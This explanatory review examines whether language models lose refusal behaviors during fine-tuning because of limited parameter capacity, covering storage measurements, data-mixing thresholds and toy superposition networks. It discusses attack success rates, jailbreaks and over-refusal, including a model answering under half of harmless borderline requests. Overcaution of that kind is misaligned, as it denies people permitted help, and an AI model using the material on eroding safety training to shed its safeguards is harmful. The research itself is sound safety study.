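# How a model divides limited parameter capacity between capabilities and safety behaviors

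## What limited capacity means and what the question is

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time. Almost everything it has learned is stored in its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed once people start using the model. Developers choose the number of parameters before training begins. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists sizes from about 1.1 billion to about 379 billion parameters. The same parameters have to support capabilities such as French grammar and long division, and safety behaviors such as refusing a request for a bomb recipe.

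Further training on harmless material, such as mathematics problems, can weaken refusals of that kind, as *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes, while the model's other abilities largely survive. One proposed reason is that the model has too few parameters to hold everything, so it loses the safety behavior. If so, bigger models or spare parameters should help preserve the refusals; otherwise, developers have to look to the training data and method instead.

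### How a model is built and where safety comes in

In training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, computes an error score called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens and gives the model most of its knowledge. Each later stage starts with the parameters from the previous stage and, by default, can change any of them.

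The Allen Institute for AI has published the whole training sequence for one family of models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the quantities. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a further 50 or 100 billion tokens accustomed the model to long documents. The model learned to behave as an assistant only after these stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate sample answers. Preference training used pairs of answers to the same prompt and raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and received a score for each.

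Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Customers do it too, often long after the developer has finished. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the datasets used at this stage are often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus.

Safety examples are a small part of fine-tuning, which is itself a small part of training. Ettinger and colleagues counted 2,268,468 prompts in the fine-tuning data for their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, of which 89,642, about 4 percent, concerned safety. Mathematics and science prompts outnumbered safety prompts by more than ten to one. Developers train for safety after pretraining for practical reasons. A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not yet answer requests, so it has little to refuse. A developer who changes a policy would also rather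 repeat a few days of fine-tuning than months of pretraining.

Some researchers now start safety training earlier. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B on about 105 million tokens of worked reasoning about risky requests before fine-tuning. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) attaches written reflections to selected documents throughout pretraining. These remain exceptions, and most of the evidence that safety behaviors are fragile comes from models that learned them late in training.

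### Three senses of capacity

In the plainest sense, a model's capacity is the amount of information it can store, measured in bits. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* has 1.08 billion parameters of 16 bits each, about 17 billion bits in all, and was pretrained on 5.03 trillion tokens. Even if training could use every bit, the model would have only about one three-hundredth of a bit per token, so it cannot store a copy of its training text. It must lose most of the details, and the interesting question is which ones.

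Capacity can also mean the room a model has for separate directions. Between layers, a model represents each token as a list of numbers, and researchers treat a feature ("this text is French", "this request is dangerous") as a direction in the space those numbers define. If the list has only two numbers, the space is a flat plane. Two features fit at right angles, and switching one on leaves the reading for the other at zero. If three features are spaced 120 degrees apart, switching any one on at full strength shifts the reading for each of the others by minus one half. Researchers call this crowding superposition and the resulting shifts interference.

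A model's storage and its number of directions grow at different rates. From the smallest to the largest K2-Horizon model, the parameter count rises about 350-fold, while the list of numbers passed between layers only quadruples in length, from 1,536 to 6,144. "A bigger model" is therefore ambiguous in this debate, because it can mean more storage or more directions.

Room for change during fine-tuning is a different kind of capacity. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to add to them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or nearly 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA correction of rank 8 is the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many as the original. However long training lasts, the correction can change the matrix's output along at most eight independent directions.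 A low rank limits what new training can add, but it may also limit what new training can damage, so it might help protect safety.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) examines how much capacity a behavior needs by looking for the shortest program that brings a model to a given score on a task. The program can use the model's weights without counting them toward its length. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some tasks. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the added information is about one hundred-thousandth of the model's size.

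The tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, not refusal, and a short program does not show that a behavior depends on few weights. Still, if refusal takes nearly as few bits, a model seems unlikely to run out of bits for it. Any shortage of capacity for refusal would then have to be a shortage of directions or of room for change.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses the term capability headroom for the share of a model's budget that remains after safety corrections. Real corrections do not set weights aside for safety alone, and the paper warns that headroom is "a conceptual budget, not a parameter count".

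### The hypothesis and its predictions

Neural networks often lose earlier learning when they train on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The capacity-pressure hypothesis is that safety behaviors are lost before capabilities because the model has too little capacity for both. Training reduces average error, so by this reasoning, when the parameters can't serve every purpose, they end up serving whatever lowers that average most. Refusals matter in only a few percent of the training examples, or in none of them when the data is a customer's, so losing refusals raises the average error little.

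*aiXamine* (2026), which compares many models on safety, security and privacy tests, proposes a similar idea. Scores rose almost linearly with size up to about 4 billion parameters, and the paper conjectures that smaller models "may lack the capacity to fully generalize safety principles". Above that size, more parameters alone were not enough. This conjecture is about how well models learn safety, while the hypothesis is about how easily they lose it afterwards.

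If the hypothesis is right, four things should follow:

1. Smaller models lose safety more easily than larger ones that went through the same training.
2. Of two models of equal size, the one packed with more learning per parameter loses safety more easily.
3. Taking room away from a finished model, by storing its weights less precisely or deleting some of them, harms safety before it harms capability.
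4. Adding parameters, or reserving some for safety, relieves the problem.

How much a model has learned per parameter can't be measured directly, so researchers usually use the number of pretraining tokens per parameter instead. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a rule that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Recent production models are trained on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Four of the K2-Horizon models share one corpus of 22 trillion tokens, which is about 3,100 tokens per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 690 for the 32-billion-parameter one. On a fixed corpus, a smaller model always gets more tokens per parameter, so comparing models within such a family can't separate the effect of size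 from the effect of tokens per parameter. Training also differs within the K2-Horizon family, since the smallest model was trained on less than a quarter as much text as those four and went through different post-training.

### The rival explanations

None of the main alternatives needs a shortage of room.

- Safety data are few: according to *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), a disturbance changes a model's fit to each dataset in inverse relation to that dataset's size, so the small safety set suffers most.
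- Safety sits in a sharply curved part of the loss landscape: in the account of Springer and colleagues, it depends on a few directions in which a small step does great harm, and the path of ordinary fine-tuning bends toward them.
- Safety training is shallow: it often adapts only the first few tokens of an answer, in Canale's summary of earlier work, and leaves most of what lies beneath as it was.
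- Safety shares weights with the skills that the new training revises, so the new learning overwrites it.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, finds that the evidence is consistent with shallowness in selected models but is not enough to establish that post-training changes only style.

Several of the four predictions don't distinguish well between these explanations. More pretraining uses more of a model's capacity, but it also makes the safety data a smaller share of the whole, so the explanation based on scarce safety data makes the same prediction. Rounding the weights reduces capacity, but it also changes every weight slightly, which is enough to do harm where the loss is steep. Reserving weights for safety would protect safety behavior from being overwritten whether or not the model was full. Model size is a better test. *Language Models Resist Alignment*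 reports that the pull back toward pretrained behavior grows stronger in larger models, whereas a shortage of capacity should produce the opposite.

### Measuring what is lost

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with, so a lower rate is safer. The requests may be plain or disguised, and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether each answer counts as compliance. *K2-Horizon* describes two mistakes that judges tend to make. They mark a refusal as harmful because the request was alarming, or they mark a harmful answer as safe because it opened with a disclaimer.

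A model that refused everything would have a perfect ASR, so careful studies also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The largest K2-Horizon model answered only 47.5 percent of one hard set of such requests. An average safety score can hide a shift between resisting jailbreaks (disguised or manipulative requests) and answering harmless requests. This model and its predecessor, K2-V2, both averaged 0.901 across all chat safety tests, but K2-V2 scored higher on resisting jailbreaks, at 0.967 against 0.918, and lower on harmless requests, at 0.637 against 0.800.

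Capability is easier to score than safety because most capability benchmarks have right answers, and the result is a percentage correct. But it is hard to show that safety fell more than capability.

Suppose that fine-tuning raises a model's attack success rate (ASR) from 2 to 20 percent and lowers its accuracy on a four-option exam from 70 to 66 percent. Harmful answers have increased tenfold, but safe answers have fallen from 98 to 80 percent, a relative loss of about 18 percent. Accuracy has fallen by about 6 percent of its old value, so safety fell about three times as far. But guessing alone would earn 25 percent on the exam. If we count only the 45 points above chance, the model lost 4 of them, or about 9 percent, and safety fell about twice as far. The two scores also respond differently to changes in the model. The first words of an answer often settle whether the model refuses, so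 a slight change in probabilities can flip many answers at once, whereas an exam score adds up many separate pieces of knowledge.

*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) avoids part of this problem by scoring both capabilities and safety as accuracy, then dividing the accuracy lost by the accuracy before the loss. The drawback is that two of its three safety tasks are question answering, such as labeling a statement as toxic or not, and a model can keep that skill and still help with a harmful request.

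Even two ASRs may not be comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two systems each comply half the time and a judge is 80 percent accurate on both. The expected ASRs are 46 and 60 percent because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. The number of attempts matters even more. A request that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, and some published comparisons use a best-of-392 figure for one method and a single-try figure for another. A study that compares a model before and after fine-tuning can hold the number of tries constant, but it can't assume that the judge errs in the same way on both versions, since fine-tuning often changes how a model writes.

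Capability scores also vary between runs. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated their evaluations, the standard deviation was about 0.2 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and about 1.5 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A one-point drop is therefore meaningful on MMLU but within the noise on GPQA. A low attack success rate (ASR) from a very small or heavily compressed model means little without a capability score, because a badly damaged model can look safe when it can no longer write usable instructions for anything.

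## Theory of storage: how much fits in the weights and which data win the space

A 16-bit parameter could in principle hold 16 bits of information, but trained models hold much less per parameter. Researchers measure this by training models on invented data, because they know exactly how much information such data contain.

### Two measurements of storage

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. A program picked each person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer at random and wrote them up in varied sentences. A random choice among 300 universities carries about 8.2 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 300), and a whole biography carries about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. They then measured each model's loss on only the words that state a fact. If the loss on someone's university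 is 1 bit, the model has stored the other 7.2 bits. Adding up these amounts for all the people gives the total stored.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, at sizes from 1 million to 500 million parameters, and none exceeded 2.3. The models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach that rate. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter, so each bit of rarer knowledge takes up about twice as many parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

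They also rounded the finished models' weights. Going from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on the stored facts, but going to 4 bits cut storage to 0.7 bits per parameter. If a model loses safety behaviors when its weights go from 16 bits to 8, lost storage is an unlikely cause.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on meaningless sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was picked at random from 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 per sequence. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model that predicts them better than chance has memorized them. As the dataset grew, the amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubled the size of the weights but raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

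The two rates come from different tasks. A model trained on biographies also has to learn many ways of wording the same fact, which may explain part of the gap. Both rates are lower bounds, since better training might let a model store more. For a rough calculation, 2 to 4 bits per parameter is good enough.

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with ordinary text. Models memorized individual passages until they were full. With still more text, they memorized less of each passage and relied more on patterns that many passages share. This matters for the capacity-pressure hypothesis because a full model would lose refusals sooner if it had memorized them as individual examples than if it had learned them as a general pattern.

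### A claim of exponential growth

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that storage grows in proportion to size. They searched for the narrowest model that could recall every fact in a set of triples of the form (Paris, capital of, France), with the last item picked at random. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. An average width of 3.3 was enough for 45 facts, and a width of 19 for 49,920. On their fitted curve, the number of facts eventually grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.4 for each extra unit of width.

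These tiny models have a single layer, and each entity has its own token. Each token needs a row in the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. Basareh and colleagues count this table separately. In their largest case, the table has about 316,000 parameters, or 99 percent of the total, and the rest of the model has 4,617. When they count all the parameters, storage levels off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, almost the same as Allen-Zhu and Li's rate.

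One of their control experiments supports the same conclusion. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but cut the vocabulary from 9,217 tokens to 192, which shrinks the table. The width the model needed rose from 6 to 45.

Their figures imply that the whole model stored about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large vocabulary and about 1.8 with the small one. With less of the storage in the table, the other weights had to hold more.

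The same architecture needed much wider models when the search for training settings was less thorough, so published storage rates may be too low. But the result gives little reason to expect exponentially more capacity in a large language model, where the vocabulary is fixed and most names are split into several tokens.

### Which data win the space

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, work out what a model leaves out when it learns from a mixture of web text and a small set of random facts. They consider an ideal learner that can store at most M bits about its data and uses them to make its average loss as low as possible. This is a knapsack problem, in which the learner fills its limited space with whatever lowers the loss most per bit.

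For the facts alone, if each appears with the same frequency p, each bit of capacity used to store them lowers the loss by p until the learner has stored them all. The amount stored then grows steadily with the learner's size, as Allen-Zhu and Li found.

Allocating more capacity to web text has diminishing returns. The loss on web text typically follows a power law, C + A/M^α, where M is the capacity allocated to it in bits, C and A are constants, and α, the loss exponent, measures how quickly larger models improve. The next bit therefore lowers the loss by αA/M^(α+1), which shrinks as M grows.

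Let the mixing ratio r be the share of the training data made up of facts. A bit used for facts is worth r × p, and the next bit used for web text is worth (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1). In a small model, the bit for web text is always worth more, so facts get no space. As the model grows, the value of another bit for web text falls until it equals the value of a bit for facts. Every further bit then goes to facts until all of them are stored.

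Setting the two values equal gives three thresholds, which hold approximately when r is small:

- The smallest model that learns the facts has a capacity proportional to (1/(rp))^(1/(α+1)).
- The smallest mixing ratio that works is proportional to 1/(p × M^(α+1)).
- The lowest frequency at which a model learns a single fact is proportional to 1/M^(α+1).

Gu and colleagues tested this by mixing invented biographies into educational web pages. One model, with 70 million parameters, was trained on 320,000 biographies. When the biographies made up 10 to 25 percent of the data, it got less than 1 percent of the facts right, about the same as guessing. It got 7.3 percent right when they made up 30 percent of the data, and 58.1 percent right at 45 percent. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies stayed near zero until they exceeded 30 percent of the data, and reached 80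 percent accuracy at 40 percent.

More training barely helped. At a mixing ratio of 20 percent, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model 16 times longer, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, and the larger model 4 times longer, but both stayed near zero.

The 320,000 biographies would have fitted easily in the 70-million-parameter model. At about 46 bits each, they come to about 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of what the model can hold at 2 bits per parameter. In another test, a 410-million-parameter model had enough room for 1.28 million biographies but learned almost nothing from them when they made up 20 percent of the training data. When Gu and colleagues removed 44 percent of the biographies and kept that share the same, each remaining one came up more often, and accuracy rose to about 40 percent.

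The same jumps appeared when the task was to calculate the slope of a line, where the model had to learn a procedure rather than memorize answers. That makes the result more relevant to refusal, which is also closer to a procedure than to a fact about a person.

### How rare is too rare

Gu and colleagues measured a loss exponent of 0.283 on their web text, so the frequency threshold for learning a fact should fall in inverse proportion to model size raised to the power 1.283. A model ten times larger should therefore learn facts about 19 times rarer (10^1.283 ≈ 19). If a fact must appear once per million tokens for the smaller model to learn it, once per 19 million should be enough for the larger one.

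To check this, they trained models on 10,000 biographies, some much more frequent than others, and recorded the threshold frequency at which accuracy first fell below 80 percent. The measured exponent was 1.152, which makes the threshold about 14 times lower instead of the predicted 19. This is fairly close for such a simple theory. In published Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency, the threshold also fell roughly as a power of model size, though the exponent differed between families.

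Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, finds a similar pattern on a larger scale. Li asked models 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity and compared the scores of 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Newer models did not know detectably more than older ones of the same size, although they reason better. Li's explanation is that skills such as reasoning can be compressed into fewer parameters, while an arbitrary date has to be stored. Even the largest models miss many obscure facts, so in this sense every current model has too little capacity.

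Small models may miss rare things for reasons other than lack of space. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) attributes the advantage of larger models to what happens during training, when tasks compete for resources and a larger model better retains what it learned from one rare example until the next arrives. Gu and colleagues' theory leaves this out because it assumes an ideal learner that never forgets.

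Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on a set of useful biographies, but drew seven eighths of the training data from junk biographies of 100 million other people, most of which the model never saw. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model had stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk. The model learned almost nothing from the junk, so the junk can't have taken up the space. Instead, it slowed the learning of the useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of each useful biography, the reduction shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, with no added parameters.

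When a small model fails to learn something rare, the cause may be a shortage of space, forgetting between examples, or noise from other data. All three problems shrink with a larger model or more frequent examples, so comparing model sizes alone can't show which one is the cause. *Why Larger Models Learn More* suggests that raising a task's frequency may be more efficient than using a larger model.

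### How much room safety needs

A preference label records which of two answers is better, so it carries at most 1 bit. A set of 100,000 labels carries at most 100,000 bits. A model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 16 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, which is 160,000 times as much.

The labels need so little room because they build on knowledge the model already has. To refuse a request for a nerve agent, a model has to recognize the request when it uses a chemical name, slang or Portuguese, or when it is split into harmless-looking steps. Most of the knowledge this takes comes from pretraining, and none comes from the label. Most of it also helps the model answer ordinary questions about chemistry or translate Portuguese, so it takes up no extra room.

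Some knowledge is useful for little besides safety, such as the code words of a small extremist group. If the model stored 100,000 such items at 50 bits each, they would take up 5 million bits, which is also a small share of its capacity, about 0.03 percent.

But the biographies were also small, and the models still failed to learn them. In the knapsack theory, a model fills its limited space with whatever lowers the average loss most per bit, which gives a general rule a large advantage over a rare fact. As an invented example, suppose a rule for refusing takes 10,000 bits and lowers the loss by 1 bit in each of the 4 percent of examples that call for a refusal. Each bit of the rule then lowers the average loss by 0.04/10,000, or 4 millionths of a bit per example. A bit used to store a fact that comes up in one example in a million lowers it by only 1 millionth. A model short of room might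 therefore keep the general habit of refusing and lose the unusual cases, such as the code words.

This fits *aiXamine*'s conjecture that very small models may be unable to generalize safety principles fully. It fits less well with cases where fine-tuning makes a model comply with obviously harmful requests.

### Does the theory apply to safety training?

Gu and colleagues' learner starts from scratch and trains on all its data in one mixture, whereas safety training usually comes late and a customer's fine-tuning comes later still. If the customer's data are all mathematics problems, remembering how to refuse does nothing to lower the loss, and neither does remembering French or history. In the theory, all three have exactly zero value at that point, so the capacity-pressure hypothesis needs some other explanation for why refusals would be lost first.

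The amount of new material is also small. Ten thousand mathematics problems of 500 tokens each make 5 million tokens. Even at 2 bits of new information per token, that is 10 million bits, or about 0.06 percent of what an 8-billion-parameter model can hold. This is more than all the safety labels contain, so new learning could in principle displace them, but a general shortage of space doesn't explain why it would displace them in particular.

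Gu and colleagues ran one experiment that resembles later training. They continued training a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters on a mixture of 80 percent general text and 20 percent biographies. The model learned almost none of 2.56 million biographies, but when they kept only half of the biographies, it got 33 percent of the facts right. Thresholds can therefore also affect what a model learns in a later stage. This bears on how well a small model learns safety behavior, but doesn't show how easily the model loses that behavior afterwards.

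The theory also assumes that the facts and the web text have no information in common. That is reasonable for facts about invented people but not for safety behaviors, which share a lot of information with ordinary knowledge. The same stored bits can serve both, so safety should take less capacity to keep than the theory implies. The overlap also leaves refusals open to being overwritten, which is the rival explanation and does not require a shortage of capacity.

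Finally, the theory predicts that a model short of space will lose whatever is rare, whether or not it concerns safety. Minor languages and obscure history should be lost along with unusual refusals. Most studies compare refusals with scores on broad exams, which mostly test common knowledge and skills. If refusals fall further than exam scores, the reason could be that refusals were rarer in training. A fairer test would compare refusals with equally rare facts, such as those in Li's harder questions. It would also have to measure knowledge separately from willingness to answer, because refusals can hide tens of percentage points of a model's knowledge, as Li notes.

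## Toy networks: how features share space and which are forgotten

Refusals need few bits, so if a model is short of anything for them, it is more likely to be directions than storage. Researchers study shortages of directions in toy networks, which are small enough to let them choose every feature and see where training puts it.

### Sharing a dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the network that most of this work uses. Its input x is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is often zero and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. A table of weights W squeezes the list into a shorter one, h = Wx, and the network then tries to rebuild the input from it:

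x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here Wᵀ is the same table used in reverse, b is a constant added to each output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature's column in W is its direction in the smaller space. Elhage and colleagues set how often each feature is active and its importance, which is how heavily an error on it counts in the loss.

In one experiment, a network had to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always active, the network gave the 5 most important a dimension each and dropped the other 15. When features were active less often, it represented more of them by letting their directions overlap, and the less important features began to overlap first.

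Sharing space is worthwhile when features are rare, because they are then seldom active at the same time. Suppose a network has to carry two equally important features, x and y, in a single number. It can store x and ignore y, or it can store the difference x − y, so that a positive number means x and a negative one means y. If x is 0.8 and y is 0, it stores 0.8 and both outputs are correct. If x is 0.8 and y is 0.5, it stores 0.3 and outputs 0.3 for x and 0 for y. This error is an example of interference.

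Sharing causes errors only when both features are active. If each is active with probability p, independently of the other, the average loss from sharing is p²/3. Ignoring one feature, y, gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4, since the network can still output y's average value. Sharing has the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.05 its loss is about 19 times smaller.

Whether sharing is best also depends on the features' relative importance. Suppose errors on y count I times as much as errors on x. At p = 0.05, sharing is best for any I between about 1/37 and 37. At p = 0.5, the range shrinks to between 2/3 and 3/2, and outside it the network does better to drop the less important feature. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this kind and found that the switch between dropping a feature and sharing was abrupt.

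"Toy Models of Superposition" also varies how often a single feature is active. When five equally important features shared a plane and each was active 5 percent of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon. As one feature became rarer, the others moved toward it, leaving it less room. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, and the network no longer represented the rare feature.

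### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, give a formula for the fraction of a dimension that feature i receives:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

W_i is the direction of feature i, and the dot product of two directions measures how much they overlap. The sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others gets a share of 1, and one the network doesn't represent gets 0.

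In the earlier example, three features have directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane. Each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the other two, so its share is 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The three shares add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane. Two opposite directions on a line get 1/2 each, and the five directions of a regular pentagon get 2/5 each.

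The features' shares can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so giving one feature more space leaves less for the others. Scherlis and colleagues show that in the best allocation, a little more space would lower the loss equally for every feature that has only part of a dimension. The most important features may get a full dimension, while the least important get nothing. This is close to the knapsack reasoning of Gu and colleagues, with dimensions in place of bits.

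Scherlis and colleagues worked out the cutoffs exactly for one simple network. Here, λ is the importance at which a feature gets a full dimension. If all features are active 5 percent of the time, the network drops only those with an importance below about 6 percent of λ. If they are active 30 percent of the time, the cutoff rises to 40 percent of λ. If they are active 60 percent of the time or more, features don't share dimensions, so each gets a whole one or none.

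These results complicate the prediction that larger models should keep safety behaviors better. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned, so the average room per feature stayed the same. In Scherlis and colleagues' solution, where importance varies, a wider network has a lower λ, so a feature of middling importance gets a larger share. Extra width should therefore help a safety feature only if the features the network adds matter less to the loss than the safety feature does.

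### Which features a network forgets

The networks described so far trained on all their features at once, so they provide little evidence about forgetting. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a sequence of tasks, each with its own features. A fixed random network turned combinations of 50 features into signals of 2,000 numbers, and a fixed rule sorted them into 25 classes. The trained network had to compress each signal into 9 numbers in one setting and 5 in another, then name the class. Each training batch mixed new examples with some from earlier tasks, a method called replay.

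Because Wasilewski and colleagues knew the true features, they could feed them in one at a time and record the list of numbers that each produced, w_i. They took two measurements from it:

- The strength R of a feature is the length of w_i.
- The overlap S is the sum of (w_j · v_i)² over all the other features j, where v_i points the same way as w_i but has length 1.

For the three directions at 120 degrees, R is 1 and S is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. In this study, forgetting means a feature's strength falls over time. Wasilewski and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts the rate of change from R, S and the time since the feature first appeared.

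Features that were both weak and heavily overlapped lost strength fastest. Strong features held up well even when many others shared their direction, and for some of them, more overlap was associated with slightly better retention. Features in crowded directions were most fragile soon after they appeared and became more stable later.

In terms of strength R and overlap S, Scherlis and colleagues' formula gives a feature's share of a dimension as R²/(R² + S). With R = 1 and S = 1/2, the share is 2/3, as before. If the feature is half as strong and the overlap stays the same, the share falls to 1/3. This means that the features Wasilewski and colleagues' networks forgot fastest were those with the smallest shares, though Wasilewski and colleagues do not make this connection.

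Rarer features overlapped more but also tended to be stronger, which seems to point the other way for safety. However, all the features in a given run were equally rare, so this compares runs and doesn't show what happens to a single rare feature among common ones. The pentagon experiment is closer to that case, and there the network stopped representing the rare feature.

The study has other limits. A shorter w_i doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer, because the classifier may still be able to read it, and Wasilewski and colleagues did not link the loss of strength to accuracy. The terms in the fitted equation varied between runs, although the main pattern of signs was stable. Every network had a deliberately tight bottleneck, and there was no comparison network with room for every feature, so the experiment can't show that lack of room caused the forgetting. A customer who fine-tunes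 a model on mathematics problems usually replays no safety examples, so forgetting could be worse in that model than in these networks.

### When overlap helps

In most of these experiments the features were unrelated, so any overlap between them was noise. Real features often occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on Wikipedia text. Each feature was the presence or absence of one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words like "the". The network placed "December" near "Christmas", so that when both words appeared, the signal for one helped rebuild the other. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

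How well a network rebuilds a feature can depend heavily on whether related features are present. The network rebuilt the word "Beatles" very poorly when given that word alone, but did better in 81 percent of cases when the passage also contained related words, such as the band members' surnames. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative constant usually kept the network from outputting "Beatles" by mistake. Networks relied on such arrangements more when the bottleneck was tight or when training penalized large weights, as training for language models commonly does.

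A model might recognize dangerous requests in a similar way, partly from the words that usually surround them. This would save room, but recognition could weaken when a disguised request lacks those words or when later training moves the neighboring features. Wasilewski and colleagues tested each feature alone, which is a problem because a feature like "Beatles" would probably look weak in that test even though it works well in context.

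If there is too little room even for this arrangement, related features can merge. Elhage and colleagues found that a network with space for only one of two correlated features stored their sum and lost their difference. If a very small language model merged "question about chemistry" with "dangerous question about chemistry", it could not tell them apart and would have to refuse both or answer both. Such a model would never have learned the distinction, which is closer to *aiXamine*'s conjecture about small models than to forgetting.

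### Abundance and scarcity

Attackers can also exploit overlap, because a small disturbance spread across many features can add up to a large error in one of them. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, vulnerability to such disturbances more than tripled as superposition formed. They suggested that making a network robust would require removing superposition, leaving it with fewer features. If so, this kind of safety would always reduce capability to some degree.

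Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this on image classifiers in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They used adversarial training, which means training a network on images altered to mislead it. The true features of such networks are unknown, so they estimated them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They then computed an effective number of features, which is ten for ten equally active features but close to one if a single feature dominates.

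The effect of adversarial training depended on the network's capacity relative to its task. When networks had to distinguish two classes, the effective number of features rose, in some cases doubling. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60 percent. Networks with a single layer of 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues call the low-capacity regime scarcity and the high-capacity regime abundance, and they suggest that a network may need spare capacity to become robust without losing capability.

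This is the clearest support in this group of studies for the idea that capacity matters when a network has to learn a protective behavior alongside its ordinary task. But it concerns what a network gives up while learning to be robust, and doesn't test whether later training removes the robustness. The pattern also has exceptions that Bereska and colleagues could not explain. For example, mild adversarial training sometimes added features, while stronger adversarial training of the same network removed them.

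Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found that a network can drop features even when it has room for them. The experiment used 100 features and 20 dimensions. Thirty features had large values, up to 6, and seventy had small values, up to 0.2. When features were active at the two lowest frequencies tested, ordinary training kept all 100. Adversarial training dropped exactly the seventy small ones at every frequency tested. In this setup, the disturbance allowed in adversarial training was several times larger than any value a small feature could take, so the small features no longer helped lower the loss. Changing what training rewarded was enough to remove them. The capacity-pressure hypothesis would need to rule out this explanation in the case of safety behaviors.

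### From toy networks to language models

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis with partial support. One reason to believe it is that many neurons in these models respond to several unrelated things, as they would if features shared neurons. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons also respond this way when features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons.

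In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the layer's activity. Many features matched recognizable concepts, though rarer concepts appeared only in larger autoencoders. Some features concerned deception, flattery or dangerous content, and turning them up or down changed the model's output.

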